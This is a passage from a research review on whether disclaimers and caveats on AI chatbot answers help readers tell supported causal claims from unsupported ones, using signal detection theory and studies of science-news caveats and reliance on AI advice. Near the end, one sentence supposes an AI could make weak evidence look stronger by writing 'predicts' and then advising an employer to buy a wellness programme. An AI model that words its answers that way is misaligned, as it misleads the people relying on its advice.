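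For questions about medical images, Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in the share of answers with disclaimers, from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 68.8 per cent of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin photographs. A simple average over the four models from 2025 would be about 10 per cent.

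The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, which bypass the chat window, so their results do not show whether companies removed any notices from their products. They also tested no models newer than early 2025.

The loss of these disclaimers may not matter much to someone judging a causal claim, because "I am not a doctor" is equally true whether an answer is based on a large trial or a weak correlation. How often the disclaimers appeared varied mainly by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached them to 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health and 0.3 per cent of those about medication safety.

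More specific health cautions can also depend on the subject. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of patients' conversations with a health chatbot, found that the chatbot usually gave cautions about medication but tended to encourage diagnostic tests. The paper attributes this to safety rules that protect users from acting on medical advice unsupervised and protect developers from legal claims, while the cost of extra tests falls on patients and the health system. A patient could therefore read several cautions about a well-studied drug and none about a diagnostic test with little evidence behind it.

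### How much a caution reveals about a claim

A caution helps a reader pick out weak claims only if it appears more often on unsupported claims than on supported ones. Suppose a caution appears on a share *u* of unsupported claims and a share *s* of supported claims. When readers see it, the odds that the claim is unsupported (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't) should change as follows:

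odds after seeing the caution = odds before × *u* / *s*

A fixed notice appears on every answer, so *u* and *s* are both 1 and seeing it doesn't change the odds that a claim is unsupported, though it may still affect how much people trust the AI in general. A caution written by the model can change those odds. If it appears on 60 per cent of unsupported claims and 10 per cent of supported ones, seeing it multiplies the odds by six. If it appears on 60 per cent of both, it is as uninformative as the fixed notice, however specific it sounds.

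Readers may also draw conclusions from the absence of a caution, which multiplies the odds by (1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*). With shares of 60 and 10 per cent, this is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, so an answer without a caution deserves somewhat more trust. If the same model's cautions were ten times rarer in practical advice, at 6 and 1 per cent, a caution would still multiply the odds by six. Its absence, however, would multiply them by 0.94 / 0.99, or about 0.95, which is almost no reassurance. A reader who had learned from the model's more academic answers that weak evidence comes with a caution would then trust its advice too much.

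These shares are invented. Okumura's rates are estimates of *u* for four models, and they range from almost zero to 100 per cent depending on the prompt. Okumura did not measure *s*, because none of the scenarios had strong evidence.

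## How to tell better judgment from general wariness

To find out whether a warning improves readers' judgment, a study has to include both supported and unsupported causal claims. In the simplest design that works, a two-by-two, every participant reads both kinds of claim and is randomly assigned to see the warning or not. The researchers then compare the four acceptance rates. Using separate groups is safer than showing everyone claims with and without the warning, because someone who has just read a warning may stay wary when the next claim comes without one.

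Here are invented results for two warnings, A and B:

| Invented example | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% |
| Warning A | 68% | 45% |
| Warning B | 80% | 45% |

Both warnings cut acceptance of unsupported claims by the same amount, but only warning A also made readers reject more of the supported ones.

### Discrimination and strictness

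Warning A lowered acceptance by 12 points for supported claims and by 15 for unsupported ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from 20 points to 23. We should expect this wider gap if readers simply became stricter, even if their judgment did not improve. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, shows that differences in average ratings can mislead researchers in the same way, and recommends measures from signal detection theory instead. The theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgments, and Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War.

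The theory assumes that each claim gives the reader some impression of how well supported it is. The impressions vary from claim to claim and form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for supported claims centred higher. A reader accepts every claim that makes a stronger impression than some cut-off. If H is the share of supported claims that readers accept and F is the share of unsupported claims that they accept, then:

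d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent.

The formulas follow from the positions of the two curves and the reader's cut-off. If the unsupported curve is centred at 0, the supported curve is centred at d′ and the cut-off is at k, then z(F) is −k and z(H) is d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the curves, which measures discrimination. The second formula gives the criterion, c, as k − d′/2, which is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means a stricter reader. A study with only unsupported claims measures only F, so it cannot separate discrimination from the criterion.

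| Invented example | d′ (discrimination) | c (strictness) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Warning A | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| Warning B | 0.97 | −0.36 |

Warning A produced general wariness: it made readers stricter without changing how well they distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones. Warning B improved that discrimination, which d′ measures. If we picked one supported and one unsupported claim at random, the supported one would make the stronger impression about 66 per cent of the time at a d′ of 0.59 and about 75 per cent of the time at 0.97, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The readers studied by Bleske-Rechek and colleagues had a d′ close to zero, because they drew causal conclusions about as often from non-experimental studies as from experiments.

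Warning B also raised c, even though readers accepted as many supported claims as before. A rise in c therefore does not show harm by itself, and a study has to report it together with d′.

### When general wariness reduces errors

A warning that only makes people stricter can still save them from mistakes if most of the claims they meet are weak. Suppose an error is either rejecting a supported claim or accepting an unsupported one. Out of 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, readers without a warning would reject 16 of the 80 supported claims and accept 12 of the 20 unsupported ones, making 28 errors. The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

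| Unsupported claims per 100 | Errors with no warning | Errors with warning A | Errors with warning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 34.6 | 25 |
| 50 | 40 | 38.5 | 32.5 |
| 60 | 44 | 39.8 | 35 |

Warning A adds 12 errors for every 100 supported claims and prevents 15 for every 100 unsupported ones. If p is the share of claims that are unsupported, the warning adds as many errors as it prevents when 12(1 − p) = 15p, or when p is about 44 per cent. In an experiment with equal numbers of each kind, warning A would make readers slightly more accurate, but it would make them less accurate on a chatbot whose causal claims were mostly supported. In this model, d′ does not depend on p.

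The break-even share also depends on how much harm each error does. If accepting an unsupported claim does three times as much harm as rejecting a supported one, warning A is worth having once 21 per cent of claims are unsupported. If rejecting a supported claim does three times as much harm, the share has to reach 71 per cent. The first case might apply to an employer deciding whether to pay for a wellness programme, and the second surely applies to a smoker deciding whether to quit. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, similarly say that rejecting the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines was arguably more harmful than believing that 5G towers caused the disease.

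So calling a warning's effect "general wariness" is not always a criticism. But a company that puts one warning on every answer does not know how strong the evidence is behind the next claim a user asks about, or what the user will do with the answer. A warning like B, which helps users tell supported claims from unsupported ones without lowering their acceptance of supported claims, reduces errors for any mixture of claims that includes unsupported ones.

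### "Possible, but not shown"

These calculations treat every response as either acceptance or rejection, which is too crude for causal claims. When the only evidence is a correlation, the right response is usually that X may cause Y but the evidence does not show it. People cannot give that answer to a yes-or-no question, and a reader who concludes that X does not cause Y scores as correct.

In another invented example, 100 readers see a bare correlation. Before a warning, 60 say that X causes Y, 35 say that this is possible but not shown, and 5 say that X does not cause Y. After the warning, the numbers are 45, 15 and 40. F falls from 60 to 45 per cent, the same as with warning B, so d′ rises if acceptance of supported claims stays the same. But the number who give the right answer, "possible but not shown", falls from 35 to 15, because the warning has mostly replaced over-acceptance and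 sensible uncertainty with over-rejection.

Asking people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 solves part of the problem. Researchers can then calculate H and F at many cut-offs, counting ratings above 20 as acceptance, then ratings above 40, and so on. Plotting H against F gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the full curve is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting as half. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham prefer this method because, unlike the simple formulas for d′ and c, it does not require the two bell curves to have the same spread.

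However, the area depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose one reader gives "smoking causes lung cancer" 60 and "wellness programmes cut medical spending" 20, while another gives them 95 and 50. Both put the claims in the right order, but the first reader is far too doubtful about smoking. To detect this, researchers need a benchmark for how strongly the evidence justifies each claim. They also need to ask readers separately what the study shows and what they believe, since a reader may have good reasons from other sources to believe a claim that the study doesn't establish.

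### Warnings about false news

Misinformation researchers have been applying this test to true and false news stories for several years. Their results carry over to supported and unsupported causal claims only by analogy, because an unsupported claim, unlike a false news story, may turn out to be right.

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*. They recruited almost 3,000 Americans online in May 2017. Everyone saw six false political headlines and three true ones, except a control group that saw none. Some people first read a general warning, modelled on one from Facebook, about misleading articles and how to spot them. Some saw tags under four of the six false headlines, reading either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking organisations. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 (not at all accurate)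 to 4 (very accurate). They could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

Among people who saw no tags, the general warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the difference between them could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that the warning made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. But the warning did reduce belief in true headlines, and it would have looked modestly successful if the study had used only false ones.

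The tags worked better. "Disputed" lowered ratings of tagged false headlines by 0.24 points and "Rated false" lowered them by 0.34, and neither measurably changed belief in true headlines. But the tags contained a fact-checker's verdict, and the researchers attached them only to headlines they knew were false. A company could do the same for causal claims only if it already knew which ones were unsupported.

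The general warning's effect on true headlines also depended on whether people saw "Rated false" tags on some headlines. Among those who did, the warning had practically no effect on true ones. Perhaps they took the tags to mark the headlines the warning was about, so they had less reason to doubt the rest. The experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

There is a longer dispute about games that teach people to recognise misinformation. Players of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* learn common techniques for misleading people online so that they can resist them later. The games are training rather than warnings, but they too could either improve judgment or only make people warier. Earlier studies of the games had mostly compared players' average ratings of true and false news. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues had already used signal detection theory to separate discrimination from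 bias in judgments of news, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of the game studies with ROC curves. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination, but they made players more likely to call any item false.

Researchers who had developed and tested such training then replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall.

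The larger analysis deserves more weight than the reanalysis of five studies, but it is not conclusive. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so a flaw in how the group chose its items could affect every result. For example, if the false items had unrealistically clear signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford also cites an independent experiment from 2024 in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

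An experiment on causal claims could easily have this flaw. If every supported claim mentioned a randomised trial and every unsupported one said "associated with", participants could get a high d′ just by looking for those words. The same rule would lead them to reject the evidence that smoking causes cancer, which is mainly observational. Participants could also accept that claim without judging the evidence, because most people have already heard it. Researchers could prevent both problems by using unfamiliar claims, showing each one with strong evidence to some participants and weak evidence to others, and including strong evidence that does not come from randomised trials.

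Researchers should also record what people believed beforehand. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes discrimination, the overall threshold for calling something true, and the tendency to accept information that fits one's own views. A warning about causation could strengthen that last tendency. For example, someone who likes wellness programmes might remember that correlation is not causation only when reading that the programmes do harm. An average over all claims could hide this.

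### Reliance on chatbots

Studies of AI advice usually measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the advice, and the common measures are closely related to H and F. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer a question, read an AI's advice and then answer again. They counted only the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and calculated three numbers:

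| Measure | What it counts | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Relative LLM reliance | How often people followed good advice | H |
| Relative self-reliance | How often people kept their own answer when the advice was bad | 1 − F |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | The rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice | H / F |

The first two are useful together because they show under-reliance and over-reliance separately. The ratio is harder to interpret because, in the bell-curve model, H / F rises whenever readers become stricter. In the invented example, it rises from 1.33 without a warning to 1.51 with warning A, although discrimination has not changed. A higher ratio alone is therefore not evidence that a disclaimer has helped people tell good advice from bad.

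Following correct advice is also different from believing a supported claim. If an AI makes a causal claim on weak evidence and happens to be right, a user who firmly believes it shows both appropriate reliance and over-acceptance. Measuring reliance also does not show whether users had doubts, since they may suspect that an answer is wrong and follow it anyway for lack of a better one. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on inaccurate AI answers and found that nearly all of them measured reliance, while few measured scepticism directly.

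One chatbot experiment did use signal detection theory, though it tested politeness instead of a warning. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 196 students a hard multiple-choice quiz, and 120 of them had help from a simulated chatbot. It gave correct answers to 21 of the 30 questions and plausible wrong answers to the other 9. For some students the chatbot wrote in a neutral tone, and for others it added phrases such as "with respect". Pak and colleagues report that students with the polite chatbot were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.80 against 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were also stricter about accepting answers.

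These scores seem to rest on a miscalculation. The paper gives a hit rate of 62 per cent and a false alarm rate of 20 per cent for the polite chatbot. If those were the shares of its right and wrong answers that students followed, the students could have got at most about 67 per cent of the quiz right, but they got 69. The figures make sense as shares of all 30 questions. Dividing them by the proportions of right and wrong answers gives the rates that signal detection theory needs:

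| Chatbot's tone | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 83% | 0.40 | −1.17 |
| Polite | 89% | 67% | 0.77 | −0.82 |

These rough estimates from group averages suggest that students followed most of the wrong answers in both groups, so they were much worse at spotting errors than the published scores indicate. The difference between the groups is also larger than in the published scores. It resembles warning B because the polite chatbot's wrong answers lost much more support than its right ones.

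Politeness itself may not be the reason. Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording made students pay more attention, and those students did report more mental effort. But AI models had rewritten the right and wrong answers separately, which may have added clues. In the published example, the polite version of a wrong answer about who designed Hearst Castle ends by saying that the supposed architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry". The polite version of the right answer contains no similar remark. If other wrong answers had similar endings, those endings may have worked as claim-specific warnings for some students.

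## What warnings about correlation and causation do to readers

Psychologists have added caveats to news stories, explained control groups to adults and taught school classes how to test whether a product works. These efforts often made researchers seem more cautious, or a useless treatment seem less effective, but most effects were partial. None of the experiments used AI answers, and few checked whether people still believed well-supported causal claims afterwards.

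### Caveats in science news

A caveat in a science story is a sentence or two about the limits of the research. Writers often leave caveats out, perhaps because they expect readers to find them confusing or dull. Bott, Bratton and colleagues tested whether readers do in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), using short news stories adapted from press releases.

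In the first experiment, each participant read nine stories: three without a caveat, three with a general caveat and three with a specific one. The general caveats only called for more research. In a story claiming that extra testosterone reduces empathy, for example, the scientists wanted more research before generalising their results. The specific caveat also gave a reason: the empathy test was quite simple and left out other parts of the skill. After each story, 83 participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident the researchers were in their findings, and another 81 rated how interesting the story was.

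A later experiment used caveats that began with words such as "One caveat to the findings" but gave information that had no bearing on the study's conclusions. For comparison, some stories introduced the same information with words such as "In an exciting development".

| Ending added to the story | Change in how confident the researchers seemed | d |
|---|---|---|
| General caveat | 13.6 points lower | 0.90 |
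| Specific caveat | 18.9 points lower | 1.18 |
| Nonsense caveat | 6.3 points lower | 0.21 |
| Same nonsense as exciting news | 1.2 points higher (not significant) | 0.08 |

Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and is unrelated to the d′ of signal detection theory. The d of 0.21 for nonsense caveats may be too low, because it corresponds to a gap of 6.3 points, and the paper gives a d of 0.46 for the only slightly larger gap of 7.5 points between nonsense caveats and exciting news. In points, the nonsense caveats had nearly half the effect of the general ones, though different people took part in the two experiments.

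A nonsense caveat doesn't mention a weakness in the study, and the same information had no such effect when it sounded like good news, so readers must have been responding to the signal that a caveat was coming. Real caveats send this signal too. Most of the 18.9-point fall for specific caveats also occurred with a bare call for more research, and giving the reason added only about five points.

In further experiments, Bott and colleagues again found that caveats made researchers seem more cautious. The average rating of how cautious the researchers were in their conclusions rose from 41 without a caveat to 57 with a general one and 62 with a specific one. Caveats did not make the stories less interesting or harder to understand. The effect on perceived confidence was smaller (d = 0.36) when people read complete press releases with the caveats that the writers had originally included. Researchers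 seemed more confident when the story had an appealing topic and a simple message, and this effect was about as large as that of the caveat (d = 0.40).

### Cautious researchers and convinced readers

All these ratings are of the researchers, so they do not show whether readers believed the causal claim any less. A reader could decide that the testosterone researchers were being careful and still believe that testosterone reduces empathy, or even believe it more because careful people had found it. Bott and colleagues point out that researchers can be confident about an association but cautious about its cause, and that nobody yet knew whether caveats change people's decisions. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* nevertheless cites their work as a sign that caveats may reduce unwarranted perceptions of causality.

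The stories also varied in the strength of their evidence about causes. In at least three of the nine, including the one about testosterone, the researchers had run an experiment. Others described a survey or a comparison of existing groups, such as children with slim parents and children with overweight parents. The published analysis does not separate the two kinds, so it can't show whether caveats had more effect in the stories with weak evidence.

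Only the last experiment used caveats about causation throughout. Each caveat stated that the study was correlational, that such a study cannot show cause and effect, and what kind of study could. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students read 16 press releases and decided which ones deserved a news article. The caveats made no significant difference to their choices, and the students seldom mentioned them when giving reasons. But nobody asked the students whether they believed the causal claims. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial that put similar statements into real press releases, but the trial studied 312 press releases rather than news readers.

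The statistics students in Hill and colleagues' experiment rated the causal claim itself. Adding a skeptic's alternative explanation to a correlational description lowered their ratings by only three or four points. On a scale of the same length, specific caveats in news stories lowered ratings of how confident the researchers seemed by 19 points. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but a caveat may well affect readers' impression of the researchers much more than their belief in the cause.

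The result may not apply to chatbots, because the caveats in the news stories came from the scientists who did the research, while a notice beside an AI's answer comes from the company that runs the chatbot.

### Payment and instructions

People may accept a weak causal claim because they make too little effort to judge it, or because they don't know how to. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) tested both possibilities. Participants played doctors and decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 30 imaginary patients, one at a time. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 0.

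To test whether effort mattered, the researchers offered some participants a bonus of up to £2 on top of the basic £1, reduced by two pence for every point they rated the drug above zero. The bonus did not lower the ratings, whether people learned of it just before giving their rating or before treating the first patient. The data were 6.4 and 4.8 times more likely under "no effect" than under "some effect" in the two experiments, which is moderate evidence that the bonus had no effect. Presumably most participants already thought their way of judging the drug was sound, so they did not change it when paid to be accurate. A notice that only urges readers to think carefully may fail in the same way.

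Another 200 people took part in a test of instructions. The comparison group had the usual goal of curing as many patients as possible. The others had to find out whether the drug worked. They also read a warning about the mistake people typically make, and instructions to avoid it by comparing the recovery rates with and without the drug and concluding that the drug doesn't work if the rates are the same. These participants gave lower ratings, but the effect was modest. The instructions accounted for about 3.7 per cent of the variation in ratings (eta squared = 0.037).

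The researchers had also told half the participants that money for the drug was plentiful and the other half that it was tight. People told that money is plentiful treat more patients and tend to form stronger illusions. The instructions clearly lowered the illusion only in the half told that money was plentiful, but the reductions in the two halves did not differ significantly (p = 0.485), so the instructions may have helped both.

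It is unclear which part of the instructions helped, because the warning, the method and the goal all changed together. Part of the benefit arose because people who had read the instructions gave the drug less often, and so saw more of what happened without it. Vinas and colleagues conclude that this explains the whole effect, but their estimates are less conclusive. After allowing for how often people used the drug, about 45 per cent of the instructions' effect remained, though this remainder was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

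If instructions helped only by changing which patients people choose, they would not help someone reading a finished AI answer, because that reader has no patients to choose.

### Explaining control groups

*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports four experiments that help to separate how people choose cases from how they interpret them. Some participants read one page explaining why clinical trials include patients who get no treatment. Others read the same page, then judged three claims by an invented drug company and got feedback on each. Everyone then rated a useless drug from −100 (makes the disease worse) to 100 (treats it effectively).

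In the first two experiments, participants chose which of 40 patients to treat. In the combined results, the instructions lowered the drug's rating by about seven points. About half of this drop came from people treating fewer patients. The estimate for the other half was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

In the third experiment, 382 students saw a fixed sequence of patients and made no choices. The single page made no significant difference to their ratings. The page and exercises together may have lowered ratings when 80 per cent of patients recovered, but that result was borderline, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about equally likely with or without an effect.

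The fourth experiment was the most like reading a finished answer, because participants chose once how many of the 40 patients to treat and then saw all the results on one screen. Compared with no instructions about control groups, the page and exercises lowered the rating of the useless drug by 11 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 18). The page alone lowered it by about eight, though the evidence for this was weaker. Almost none of the benefit came from treating fewer patients, so the instructions seem to have helped people interpret the summary. Some of the illusion remained, since people who had read the instructions still rated the drug above zero when most patients recovered.

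Participants could make the comparison because the screen showed how many untreated patients had recovered. An AI's answer may leave that figure out. A reader who sees only that 80 per cent of people who took a remedy got better can notice the missing figure if they understand control groups, but can't supply it.

Comparing treated and untreated people is also not enough if the groups differed from the start. The page on clinical trials did not mention random assignment. A reader who followed its advice could compare joiners with non-joiners in the Illinois wellness programme and conclude that the programme worked. The instructions correct people who forget to compare groups but could make someone more confident in a misleading comparison.

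### A lesson tested on a working drug

The instruction experiments described so far tested only ineffective drugs, so they could not show whether people judged causes better or just became more wary in general. A large trial in Spanish schools avoided this problem by also testing a drug that worked. Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, gave 1,668 pupils in 40 schools, aged about 14 on average, either a lesson on judging causes or a workshop on astronomy and space travel.

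The lesson was adapted from one that Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) had designed and tried on a small group in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*. The instructors first handed out metal rings, falsely said that a new material in them improved physical and mental abilities, and had pupils do exercises that seemed to confirm it. In the balance and flexibility exercises, for instance, volunteers always went first without the ring and then with it, so practice and warming up could explain any improvement. Ninety per cent of the pupils said the ring worked at least a little.

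The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained what had been wrong with the tests. They taught pupils to ask how many people would recover from a cold without a remedy. They also warned against unfair comparisons, such as comparing fertilised plants in rainy Bilbao with unfertilised ones in the Sahara.

Afterwards, the pupils assessed two imaginary drugs by choosing which patients to treat. One drug was useless, and 75 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The other raised the recovery rate from 12.5 to 75 per cent. Six months later, 353 pupils did a similar task about injections meant to make hostile aliens harmless. They included 96 from the same schools who had never had the lesson.

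The paper reports the effects as values of d, such as 0.48 for the useless drug, but its test statistics show that they are rank-biserial correlations. These measure how often a member of one group gives a lower rating than a member of the other, which is easier to understand as a percentage. If the lesson had no effect, a randomly chosen pupil who had taken it would give a lower rating than one who had not 50% of the time, counting each tie as half.

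| How often a pupil who had the lesson gave the lower rating | Useless treatment | Working treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lesson | 74% | 51% |
| Six months later | 63% | 54% |

Straight after the lesson, pupils had become much more doubtful about the useless drug but rated the working one about the same as other pupils did. (The paper's figure of 0.20 for the effect on the working drug appears to be a misprint for 0.02.) The lesson had therefore made them better at telling the two drugs apart rather than warier in general. After six months the benefit was smaller, and the small difference for the working treatment was not statistically significant. Martínez and colleagues still found that the lesson had lowered ratings of the useless treatment more than ratings of the working one (p = 0.040).

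Pupils who had the lesson gave the useless drug to about 53 per cent of patients, compared with 66 per cent among the others. This difference explained only about 30 per cent of the immediate improvement in their ratings. The rest may have come from paying more attention to what happened without the drug, which could also help someone reading a summary.

The results are probably less precise than they look, because the researchers assigned whole classes to the lesson or the workshop but analysed the pupils as if they were independent. But the effects were similar in a pilot study that randomised individual pupils. The effect of the working drug was also easy to recognise, since it multiplied the recovery rate by six. Pupils might have been too doubtful about a drug with a smaller effect, such as one that raised recovery from 60 to 75 per cent.

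The test did not check whether pupils could apply the lesson about fertiliser. No hidden difference between treated and untreated patients affected recovery from the imaginary diseases, so pupils could answer correctly without thinking about confounders. The lesson also took about 90 minutes and involved instructors and a staged deception. The results show that people can learn to doubt a useless treatment without doubting a good one, but a one-line warning under an AI's answer gives them far less to learn from.

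### Practice in finding other causes

To spot a confounder, a reader has to think of another explanation for the same data. Psychology students at a large university in the American Midwest practised this with a real example. A study had found that 84 per cent of workers in the best-paid jobs had taken an advanced algebra course at school, and legislatures in 20 US states then required the course for graduation.

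The students answered worksheet questions about whether the study was convincing and whether the legislatures had made a good decision. The next questions were about what would have happened without algebra, how algebra could raise earnings, and whether the people who took it differed from those who didn't. The worksheet ended with diagrams of other possible causes and an explanation of the error. At the start, 63 per cent called the decision good. By the end, more than three-quarters accepted a diagram in which some third factor led people both to take algebra and to get better jobs.

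The 97 students who completed the study also evaluated new reports and drew diagrams of possible causes a week before the worksheet, straight after it and a week later.

| | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid criticisms of a causal claim (0 to 4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Different causal explanations drawn (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| Students who rated the support for the claim above the midpoint | 48% | about the same | 37% |

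Right after the worksheet, students could list more objections, but they still gave the evidence about the same ratings. One rated a study four out of five for both quality and support while writing that a correlational study "can't determine cause". The data did fit the claim, and the students may have thought "support" meant only that. Or they may have learned the right objection and still trusted the claim.

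The later fall in ratings is hard to interpret because there was no comparison group. Repeated practice or the rest of the course could have contributed to it. General wariness could also explain the gains, because all the reports in the test made causal claims from correlational evidence.

### Concluding that there is no cause

The slogan "correlation does not equal causation" could also lead people to reject causes too readily. *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology*, by Stevens, Witkow and Isbell, describes a question about this from an exam taken by 124 of their students. The question described a study that found a positive correlation between an aspect of mood and social media use, and asked which conclusion the students could draw.

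| Answer | Share of students |
|---|---|
| A cause is possible in either direction (correct) | 63% |
| One of the two causes the other | 6% |
| A cause is not possible in either direction | 31% |

The students had learned not to infer a cause, but nearly a third ruled one out. An exam question about only whether the study proved a cause would not have revealed this, because both groups who avoided choosing a direction, 94 per cent of the students, would have got it right.

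These students had heard the slogan, but their instructors had also taught them that when two things are correlated, either might cause the other, or a third might cause both. A user who sees "Correlation is not causation" below an AI's answer doesn't get that explanation.

Stevens and colleagues suggest that the wording of "correlation does not imply causation" may be part of the problem. In logic, "imply" means to guarantee, so the phrase is true. In everyday speech, "imply" often means to suggest, and a correlation can suggest a cause. Teachers also like absurd examples, such as the correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks, where hot weather explains both. Students who mostly see examples like this may come to think that correlated things are never cause and effect.

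It is unknown whether the slogan caused the error, because the study had no comparison group of students who had not been taught it. All the students attended one small college and answered one question, and the share who ruled out a cause ranged from 23 to 46 per cent across classes. Some may have misread the answer they chose. The paper describes it in one place as meaning that a causal relationship is not possible, and in another as meaning that a causal conclusion is not possible. A student who took it to mean that the study in the question couldn't establish a cause would have understood the lesson.

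Experts can also demand too much evidence before accepting a causal claim. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics who smoked and advised tobacco firms, argued in the 1950s that the correlational evidence was too weak to show that smoking causes lung cancer. A reader who takes "correlation is not causation" to mean that a correlation rules out a causal link would go further than Fisher and reject the claim.

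### Careful wording and trust

Researchers often respond to the slogan "correlation does not imply causation" by avoiding causal words. They write that one thing "predicts" another, even when they then recommend a policy that makes sense only if the first causes the second. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, tested how this wording affects other researchers. They recruited 142 people, mostly psychology lecturers, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and showed each person summaries of two invented studies.

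One study linked children's scientific reasoning at the start of kindergarten to their chances of going to college. The other linked reading skills at about age eight to later test scores. Each participant read one summary that said "causes" and one that said "predicts". Both versions of each summary had the same data, methods and final recommendation, such as more and better science teaching for young children.

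On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the quality of the design and analysis 3.24 on average with "predicts" and 2.80 with "causes". The gap was between 0.48 and 0.80 standard deviations, depending on which participants and answers the researchers included. The more cautious wording did not make the recommendation seem less justified. Participants rated the support for it slightly higher with "predicts", at 2.24 against 2.07, though this difference was statistically significant only in the full sample.

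The experiment had no neutral version, so it cannot show whether "predicts" made the studies look better or "causes" made them look worse. Psychologists learn not to use causal language about correlational data, and they may have rated summaries lower for breaking that rule. If so, they were right to object to the wording, but they should also have objected to the recommendation in the "predicts" version, which depended on the same unproven cause.

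Many participants may not have seen "predicts" as cautious. When the researchers asked how many of the two summaries used explicitly causal language, 53 people answered "both". Only 55 of the 142 participants met all the conditions the researchers had set in advance, which included answering this question correctly. The gap in quality ratings was largest among those 55.

The experiment did not include members of the public, who may not know the rule about causal language and so may not think better of a study that follows it. If they do react like the psychologists, an AI could make weak evidence look better by writing that joining a wellness programme "predicts" lower medical bills and then advising an employer to buy one.

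## What general disclaimers do to reliance on AI answers

Researchers have tested general disclaimers on AI answers to logic questions, homework problems and medical cases, but apparently not on answers about causes. They mostly measured reliance. Only some trials measured how disclaimers affected reliance on both wrong and right advice, and their results conflict on whether a disclaimer can stop people from following wrong advice without also discouraging them from following right advice.

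### Logic questions and jars of beans

In the most informative trial, Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online and gave each of them four problems. Two were difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The other two asked participants to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed glass jar. Participants answered each problem, read advice from GPT-4o that was randomly chosen to be right or wrong, and then answered again. They earned a small bonus for good answers.

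About a quarter of the participants got advice that always ended with the same disclaimer. It began with "Remember to verify this information", followed by an explanation that the chatbot might not know the full context. Another quarter got the same advice without the disclaimer.

When the advice on a logic question differed from a person's first answer, over-reliance (switching to wrong advice) fell from 56 per cent without the disclaimer to 44 per cent with it. Under-reliance (ignoring right advice) also fell, from 34 to 29 per cent.

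Advice about the jars could be useful without being exactly right, so Bo and colleagues counted it as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's own estimate. Because people could shift their estimates only part of the way towards the advice, the researchers used three definitions of following it, ranging from any shift towards it to a shift of almost the whole distance.

| | Bad advice followed, no disclaimer | Bad advice followed, disclaimer | Good advice followed, no disclaimer | Good advice followed, disclaimer |
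|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 56% | 44% | 66% | 71% |
| Jars, any move | 85% | 78% | 91% | 91% |
| Jars, more than half the distance | 61% | 53% | 80% | 74% |
| Jars, practically the whole distance | 32% | 21% | 47% | 39% |

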